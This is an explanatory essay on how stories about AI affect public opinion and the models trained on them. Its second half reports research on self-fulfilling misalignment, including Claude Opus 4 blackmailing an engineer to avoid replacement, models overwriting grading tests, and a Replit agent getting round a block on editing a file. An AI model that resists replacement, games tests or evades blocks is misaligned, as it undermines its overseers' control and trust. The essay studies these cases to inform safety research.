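People may learn more about systemic risk from a computer model of ten banks than from a film about a killer robot, but far more people will watch the film. For decades, psychologists have studied how stories affect audiences, but they have seldom used stories about AI.

### Being absorbed in a story

Narrative transportation is absorption in a story. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) describes it as an experience in which attention, emotion and mental imagery all focus on the story's events. Absorption varies during a story, and people pay closest attention at suspenseful moments.

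Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, devised the usual measure of how absorbed a reader is in a story. Readers rate 15 statements, such as "I wanted to learn how the narrative ended", from 1 to 7, for a total between 15 and 105. They expected absorbed readers to be less inclined to argue with a story, and thought that a vivid story might have some of the force of personal experience.

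Three of the four experiments used "Murder at the Mall", a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. In the first, 97 students read it and then answered questions about violence, psychiatric patients and justice. The text draws no lessons about these topics, but the more absorbed half of the readers thought stabbings were more common, averaging 11.35 on an index of their answers, compared with 10.26 for the other half. When the first three experiments were combined, the more absorbed readers' answers were closer to the story's implications on all four topics measured.

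Green and Brock found that students' earlier beliefs about how violent the world is did not predict how absorbed they became in the story. They checked this with 50 students who had answered the same questions weeks earlier. In the second experiment, 69 students circled passages that seemed false to them, and the absorbed readers circled fewer.

The fourth experiment, with 258 students, is better evidence that absorption causes the change, because Green and Brock varied absorption themselves. In the story, a boy and his dog are stranded on an iceberg without food. Each could kill the other to survive, but neither does, and a pilot rescues them. Some students read it normally, while others had to look for words that a nine-year-old might not understand. Afterwards, students rated their agreement with statements about loyalty and friendship from 1 to 7. Those who had not read the story averaged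 4.50, those who looked for words 4.65, and those who read normally 4.86. The distraction removed more than half of the story's effect.

Telling readers that a story was fiction made almost no difference in any of the experiments. Some students learned that the murder was a doctor's dream, and the story affected them about as much as a version presented as a newspaper report. About a third of the students in the first and third experiments could not correctly say afterwards which version they had read, so in the fourth experiment Green and Brock had readers circle "fiction" or "nonfiction" before they started. Nearly all of them remembered the label, but it still had no detectable effect on their beliefs.

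The experiments used only two stories, one of which really happened, so they don't prove that labels never matter. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) pooled dozens of experiments and found mixed results on whether fiction persuades less than fact. But a writer can't assume that labeling a story as fiction will stop its implications from influencing what readers believe about the world.

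### How large are the effects, and how long do they last?

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combines 77 experimental comparisons involving 24,380 participants. The stories were films, television programmes and radio dramas on subjects such as health and prejudice. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

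| Outcome | Story compared with no message or an unrelated one | Story compared with the same information in another form |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 0.28 | 0.44 (−0.54 to 1.43) |
| Beliefs | 0.32 | 0.01 (−0.32 to 0.34) |
| Intentions | 0.30 | 0.11 (−0.25 to 0.47) |
| Behaviour | 0.21 | 0.14 (−0.16 to 0.44) |

An effect of 0.32 is modest but noticeable. If people's beliefs follow a bell curve, it would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 62nd percentile. Braddock and Dillard found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that agree with it, which corresponds to a similar effect of about 0.35.

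The second column matters more for choosing between an argument and a story, because it compares stories with lectures or leaflets that have the same content. It includes only 14 comparisons, and all the intervals include zero, so stories may be no more persuasive. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that more people are willing to watch them, which an experiment can't measure if everyone in it has to watch.

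*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) reviews 14 studies that compared a single story with a message in another form. Stories did more to change attitudes and intentions, both immediately and later, but no more to change beliefs. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis of health messages, also links stories with intentions, but it links statistics with both beliefs and attitudes. If the same is true of AI, a story might do more than an argument to make people willing to sign a petition, but no more to convince them that a takeover is likely.

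The effects seem to fade slowly. In Rahmani and colleagues' data, the average effect was 0.27 immediately after the story and 0.20 when measured between a week and two years later. However, these averages come from different experiments, and nearly all the studies that followed the same people over time found a decline. Appel and Richter had proposed the opposite, a "sleeper effect" in which belief in a story's claims grows as time passes.

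There are two reasons to expect a smaller effect from a written AI scenario. First, effects averaged 0.11 in everyday settings, with an interval that includes zero, compared with 0.32 in laboratories. Second, Rahmani and colleagues left out printed stories, and *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, which covers 25 studies and 9,330 people, found a very small overall correlation of 0.063 and no significant effect for print.

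### Experiments with messages about AI

The largest experiments on AI tested the common complaint that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which prevents researchers from changing them to fit the results. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none.

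The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was the closest result to a distraction effect. It was borderline significant after correcting for the number of tests, and it disappeared in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

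The commentary *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats these results as refuting the complaint. The results are strong evidence against the idea that an individual has a fixed amount of worry to share out. But newspapers have limited space and regulators have limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Another version of the complaint is that talk of extinction attracts investment to AI and so makes present harms worse. Swoboda and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm.

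These experiments also provide little evidence about storytelling, because Hoes and Gilardi use "narrative" to mean a point of view in a debate, and a headline has no plot to absorb a reader. They did not report a follow-up, so no one knows whether the extra concern lasted until the next day.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argues that the public becomes more concerned when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health instead of extinction. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that present harms worry people more. But the study compared subjects, and a campaigner could present either one as an argument or a story.

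The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, tested the effect of real news articles and videos, including a video of Elon Musk warning about AI. For its first study, described in *Paper Summary*, it surveyed Americans and Dutch people before and after they saw one of these items. Awareness of AI risk rose, but support for military involvement in AI development did not. Its follow-up, *AI X-risk in the News*, covered more items and added a 0-to-10 rating of concern.

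The first study had no control group, because everyone in it saw a warning. People who have just watched a video about AI and extinction can easily guess what the researchers hope to hear, and answering the same question twice may itself make them think about AI. The Observatory later estimated, in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, that awareness was rising faster than before. It suggests that progress in AI and heavy media coverage may have been responsible, so the rise can't be credited to any particular kind of message.

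A survey at Harvard in March 2026 has the same weakness. People answered it before and after a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 89 people who answered both times ended with a median estimate of 70% for the chance that unimpeded AI development leads to extinction or severe disempowerment. That figure is very high, but people who attend an event about this book are not typical of the public. The survey also cannot separate the effects of the talk, the conversation and the questions.

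No published study appears to have directly compared a thought experiment, a scenario and a work of fiction about AI, or even an argument about AI risk with a story that makes the same points. Claims that one of these methods persuades better therefore rest on research about other subjects. Researchers could feasibly test this by describing the same danger as a list of premises, a dated scenario and a short story, giving each version to a random group, and questioning everyone immediately and again a month later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, they would need about 1,600 people in each. Including a control group, the experiment would need about 6,400 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

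### *WarGames* and *The Day After*

In the film *WarGames*, a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Reagan watched it at Camp David the night after it opened on 3 June 1983, according to *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016). A few days later, he asked his advisers whether someone could really break into the government's most sensitive computers. The reply a week later was "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think," according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*.

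In 1984 the White House issued NSDD-145, which Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) calls the first White House policy directive on hacking. The case is unusually good evidence for the influence of a film because it includes a date, a question, an answer and an official document. But most retellings depend on one book, Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, so their agreement adds little further evidence.

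*WarGames* got the president to ask about a problem that experts could already describe. FindLaw notes that a few scientists had worried about network security since the first days of the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, and people inside the National Security Agency had also been giving warnings. But a president who asked "Could something like this really happen?" about superintelligence would get conflicting answers.

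The directive did not last either. It put the NSA in charge of protecting government computer systems, and civil libertarians in Congress objected. BRG's *Nervous System* reports that the government almost entirely abandoned it, and that a 1987 law gave the agency control over military computers only. The directive addressed break-ins but not the film's other danger, a military computer that cannot tell a game from a real war.

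About 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, on 20 November 1983. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties to win support, and defenders of nuclear deterrence feared that they would succeed. Researchers telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the broadcast. *Before and after the day after* reports that the film had not transformed views of nuclear war or defence. The one surprise was that it helped Reagan, as people rallied round the flag.

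The film may have changed few opinions about a nuclear freeze because most Americans already supported one. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! It’s Only a Movie!’*, cites polls from before the film in which up to eight in ten Americans supported a freeze and three-quarters expected a nuclear war within a few years. Overpeck agrees that the film had little effect on opinion about the freeze, but thinks it drew many people into the debate. A survey that measures only which side people support would not detect this.

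Some writers make the larger claim that the film helped change the policy of Reagan himself, who saw it a month early. Craig's *The Day After* (2023) lists it among the events of autumn 1983 that led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". Reagan wrote in his diary that the film had left him "greatly depressed", and that his reaction was to do everything possible "to have a deterrent" and to prevent a nuclear war (the entry is reprinted in Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers*). A supporter of either disarmament or more missiles could have written that. In the same months, the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner and came close to mistaking a NATO exercise for a nuclear attack, so we can only guess how much the film contributed to any change in policy.

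### *AI 2027* and the Citrini memo

*AI 2027* reached people in government. Congressional staff commented on drafts, and Vice President JD Vance indicated in a May 2025 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. There is a record of a question that *WarGames* prompted and a directive that followed, but no comparable record connects *AI 2027* to a particular law or order. Officials also had many other reasons to pay attention to AI in 2025, and a reader who already feared losing a race with China could find support in the scenario for going faster.

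The clearest recent claim that an AI story changed behaviour concerns the stock market. On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written with Alap Shah as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, AI agents have replaced so many office workers that consumer spending has collapsed, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, *Fortune*).

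On the Monday, the Dow Jones index lost more than 800 points and only 27% of shares rose. DePorre's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* (2026) called the memo the primary reason, although its authors had clearly stated that it was not a prediction. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said more cautiously that the fall may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

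Bloomberg's caution is justified. TheStreet Pro's *More Than Citrini, Beyond Cybersecurity and What to Do Now* notes that the financial media spent most of that day blaming President Trump's attempts to preserve his tariffs. The column attributes some of the damage to those attempts, but more to fear of AI. Investors had also been selling shares in businesses that AI might threaten since some time before the memo appeared. Comparing companies that the memo named with similar companies that it did not could separate the causes, since tariff news should affect both groups about equally.

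Even if the memo caused some of the selling, the traders need not have believed it. Someone who thinks a story is nonsense still has a reason to sell on Monday if they expect others to take it seriously. Share prices therefore reflect what traders expect of one another as well as what they think about AI. By Thursday, Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, had published a rebuttal accusing the memo of ignoring basic economics. Its economists would have had much less to rebut in a vague warning about jobs.

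### Is it fair to persuade people with a story?

Critics of doomsday stories object that they work by making readers less critical. The best evidence for this is that students who were more absorbed in a story circled fewer false notes in it. A reader absorbed in the story of Sable may not stop to ask how the AI got its molecular factories, whereas a reader given a numbered list of premises can more easily reject one. Vivid detail can also make an outcome seem more probable than it is. Green and Brock worried that people who ignore where their information comes from could be vulnerable to manipulators.

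Experiments have not found that stories change beliefs much more than lectures do, though, as they should if stories had a special power to get past people's judgement. People who resist a story's message also tend to keep their own opinions, as the makers of *The Day After* discovered. The objection that stories bypass judgement is strongest where readers have no opinion or knowledge to resist with, as is true of most people on superintelligence.

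Another criticism is that dramatic stories determine which AI risks get discussed. The journal *Nature* wrote in an editorial that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes in order to dispute it. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said more gently that the "wonderful stories" in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean it poses the greatest risk. If a parliament has one afternoon to discuss AI and uses it on the paperclip scenario, it has no time left for automated welfare decisions, even if its members are as worried about those decisions as before.

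Defenders answer that people discount risks they cannot picture. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between extinction and their own lives. The history of *WarGames* supports the defenders, since the film led to a directive that specialists' warnings had not produced. On this view, a dry argument can also bias readers, because those who cannot imagine the danger may treat a 5% risk as if it were zero.

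Both sides could be right about different readers, because the same story may lead one person to take a neglected danger seriously and another, who was already afraid, to overestimate it. Writers can reduce the harm by stating how likely they think the story is and publishing their reasons separately, as the *AI 2027* team did with its forecasts. They can also admit which details they chose for effect, as Yudkowsky and Soares did. These measures help only the readers who look for them, and some people on Wall Street were evidently not reassured by the memo's statement that it was not a prediction.

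Caveats also tend to disappear when other people retell a story. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, writes that *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* both assert that superintelligence "will almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. This describes *AI 2027* poorly, because it has a second ending in which people keep control.

Dates get the same treatment, and this can damage the writers' credibility. In January 2026, newspapers reported that the *AI 2027* team had pushed back its timeline, and some readers concluded that a prediction had failed, although 2027 was still a year away. The articles confused the most likely year with the median, a mistake the format encourages because a title gives a year without its probability. None of the surveys of AI messages measured whether such headlines make people ignore later warnings. If they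 do, the timing was unfortunate, because the team moved its forecasts earlier again within months.

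## Do stories about dangerous AI affect the systems trained on them?

AI companies train language models on text from the internet, which includes *AI 2027*, plot summaries of *The Terminator* and essays about the paperclip maximiser. In March 2025, Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, warned that training on this text might cause models to show some of the behaviour it describes. Turner's *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* calls this effect self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what a system's developers want.

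The proposed mechanism has four steps:

1. In pretraining, a company adjusts a model to predict how text continues, using a huge collection of documents.
2. Many of the documents are about AI. To predict them well, the model has to learn what AI characters usually do.
3. In later training, the company teaches the model to answer as a helpful AI assistant.
4. Someone puts the assistant in a situation that the later training did not cover, such as discovering that its owners plan to replace it. The model falls back on what it learned about AI characters in general, many of which resist.

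Models can apply what they read about an AI to themselves. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a model whose training text stated that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent makes Pangolin. When users told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. In a more worrying case, Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI during training. Anthropic thought the likely cause was that transcripts it had published from its earlier research on deception had ended up in the training text.

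### Experiments that changed the training text

Anthropic ran an early test, reported in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Hu, Wright and colleagues generated two sets of documents about Claude and trained models on one set or the other. Claude often cheats to get a high score in the first set (150 million tokens, or about 110 million words) and never does in the second (92 million tokens). The documents discussed cheating but contained no examples of it. Before this training, the largest model cheated on 4.7% of tasks that invited cheating, compared with 9.1% after training on the first set and 3.5% after training on the second.

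Realistic later training removed almost all of the worst behaviour, such as overwriting the tests that grade a program, and left slight increases in milder cheating. But the documents could still affect how models responded to further training. In an additional experiment, Hu and colleagues took models that showed very little interest in rewards and trained them in a setting that rewarded cheating. The models that had seen the documents about a cheating Claude became much more focused on reward than the others.

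For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models from scratch on different text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from about 550 billion tokens. For some models, about 1% of the text was generated articles, stories and plot summaries in which an AI behaved badly or well. For another, a filter removed most discussion of AI, including stories about characters like HAL 9000.

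The test had 4,174 questions, each with one good and one bad answer. An AI model wrote the questions from texts about AI safety. In one question, based on *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor has to choose whether to make it loyal to the developers or to itself. The table gives the share of bad answers. The generated documents covered the same situations as the questions from articles, but none were written for the questions from textbooks.

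| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks | Questions from articles, after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| AI behaving badly, added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| AI behaving badly, added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| AI behaving well, added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

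Accounts of good behaviour had a large effect, which carried over to the textbook questions and persisted after later training. The results for bad behaviour are more mixed. Guessing would give the bad answer half the time, so 51% does not show a preference for it. After later training, the model that had seen bad behaviour throughout did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because it could better distinguish the behaviour that this training discouraged. Bad examples did lasting damage only when they came late, just before the company would normally train the model to be an assistant.

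These were small models that chose between two answers and took no actions. Their later training also left out the reinforcement learning that companies use to teach models to reason. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, adds this step. The researchers trained copies of a model the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the good or bad documents from the earlier experiment. They then trained the copies to solve mathematics and programming problems, without any safety training that could hide the effect.

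On the original questions, the copies still differed in the expected direction, but by less. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on documents showing bad behaviour usually did about as well as the one trained on documents showing good behaviour, and both did at least as well as a copy trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, they did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make misbehaviour more prominent to the model, which could help it learn to behave well.

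### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

In tests set at a fictional company, Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Anthropic later blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*). Some models before Claude Haiku 4.5 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of tests, and the company said no model had done so since.

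Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain this statement in *Teaching Claude Why*. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, so it didn't cover how to act independently with tools. They think the model treated the test as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and continued it as an AI character would. In support, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related test when the AI had a name other than Claude, although it still misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude.

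They then tried to change what the model expected of AI characters. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI significantly reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Combining such stories with a larger set of documents about Claude's constitution, the principles Anthropic wants it to follow, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. About 12,000 of the stories showed characters setting boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations, and explained the characters' reasons for their decisions. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless.

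This is good evidence that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that science fiction caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. Kutasov and colleagues did not test the cause directly, which would mean removing science fiction from a large model's training text and repeating the blackmail test. The closest result is the drop from 45% to 31% in the small filtered model.

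Conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas were a more efficient remedy than stories. Three million tokens of them cut misbehaviour on a set of three tests from 22% to about 1%. Haiku 4.5 has a clean record partly because it was trained on situations very similar to the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that this method did not generalise well, and Anthropic dropped it for later models.

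The two companies' results seem to conflict, but their later training differed. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the stories had also encouraged, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to problems unrelated to the documents.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about an invented charter for assigning crews to trading ships. They then gave it 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the examples to favour the cheaper crew reduced this to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

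The reverse also happened. A model that had learned from documents to choose the cheapest crew did so 92% of the time, but only 46% of the time after training on a few examples to the contrary. A small amount of later training can therefore weaken the influence of bad documents as well as good ones.

### The case against worrying

Some readers told the AI Futures Project that publishing *AI 2027* could help cause the disaster it describes. The project's 2025 reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that later training matters more than the text a model is first trained on. Its example is Claude, which mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be rather than like the Terminator. Claude also seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, which few people on the internet and few fictional robots care about.

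The reply also argues that reinforcement learning can create bad motives even without the influence of stories. If a company rewards an AI for completing difficult tasks, the AI may learn to treat every rule as an obstacle. For example, a programming agent from the company Replit edited a file after its users told it not to. When Replit blocked its access, it wrote a separate script to get round the block and then tried to persuade users to edit the file for it. The AI Futures Project expected this kind of training to take up half of the computing power by 2026, up from 1–10% in 2025, though it knew of no formal argument that a larger share means a larger influence on an AI's values.

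Later research supports much of this argument. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether training a model on certain documents could stop it from becoming worse in other ways when it learns to cheat. The documents, about 200 million tokens in total, presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on them did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. Anthropic researchers had reported success with a similar method in 2025, so the question is not settled. Even Geodesic Research, the group behind the 6.9-billion-parameter models, now thinks that reinforcement learning on long tasks may be the most important source of misalignment, according to *Announcing Geodesic Research*.

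The argument is weaker for situations that later training does not cover, and Claude's blackmail occurred in one of these. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic fears the problem will get much worse once models think of themselves as superhuman, because what people have written about superhuman AI is much darker. Developers also cannot easily train a model on the situations a superintelligence would face, so the model might have to rely more on what it learned from text.

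### A familiar plot is weaker evidence

According to Transformer, Turner has observed that the misbehaviour researchers find in models is suspiciously similar to what people had predicted online. The predictions may have been right, researchers may look only for what they expect, or the models may have learned the behaviour from the predictions. The third explanation makes it harder to use a model's behaviour as evidence for the theory that predicted it.

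Suppose a reader gives a 50% chance to the theory that capable AI systems resist replacement because survival serves their goals. The reader expects blackmail in 80% of tests if the theory is true, and in 10% if it is false and the training text contains no such plot. One case of blackmail then raises the theory's probability to 89%. But if the plot is so common in the training text that a model would reproduce it in 60% of tests even if the theory were false, the same observation raises the probability only to 57%.

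A model with access to a company's email can do real damage by acting out a story, even if The Next Web (2026) is right that imitation makes the blackmail less mysterious than real goals would. In a fictional example, Gwern Branwen's HQU takes over the world after reading about Clippy. Imitation also does not rule out the theory, because a real AI could have the same reason to resist shutdown as a fictional one, as a science-fiction writer pointed out in a comment on Transformer's article.

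### What authors can do

The simplest option is to publish as usual. A 10,000-word story is about 13,000 tokens, so it would take nearly 400,000 such stories to match the five billion tokens about bad behaviour that Tice and colleagues added in pretraining. Kokotajlo asked Turner to make clear that people should still discuss the dangers openly, and Turner added a note headed "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations". But Turner admits that public discussion does some harm if the effect is strong and companies do nothing about it.

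Texts about a particular model need more care than stories about AI in general, because a later version of the model may identify with the character. The transcripts that influenced Claude 4 were a tiny part of its training text. Researchers who publish such transcripts could mark them so that companies can easily leave them out of training data.

Authors can also mark their websites as off limits to the programs that collect training text, though some programs will collect it anyway. Companies can filter the text, but the filter in *Alignment Pretraining* flagged more than 9% of the pretraining data. A model with little information about how AI can go wrong may also be less useful to safety researchers and to members of the public who ask about the risks. Labelling stories as examples of bad behaviour, instead of removing them, would keep that information in the model and leave the originals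 available to human readers.

The case for filtering out details of how developers monitor their systems is stronger. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that an AI without this information would have to work out for itself how to evade security and be more likely to make a mistake that reveals the attempt.

*Consider keeping your threat models private* recommends that authors hold back unusually novel or catastrophic ideas about what AI could do, and otherwise share their work openly. This option limits open discussion the most, because outsiders cannot correct errors in ideas they have never heard of, and governments cannot prepare for the threats those ideas describe.

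Authors could instead write more about AI behaving well, as the AI Futures Project also suggested. One organisation received a $5,000 grant to explore an "AI fiction publishing house" for such work. But pleasant stories about AI may not help much. Tice and colleagues found that adding novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, worked far less well than adding short documents about AI facing serious temptations. Much of the novels' text was plot and scenery, and their situations were quite unlike those in the test.

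A campaign for cheerful stories could also pressure authors to play down the danger. The documents that worked best did not play it down. Many described an AI that considered deceiving people or seizing power, and explained why the AI chose not to.
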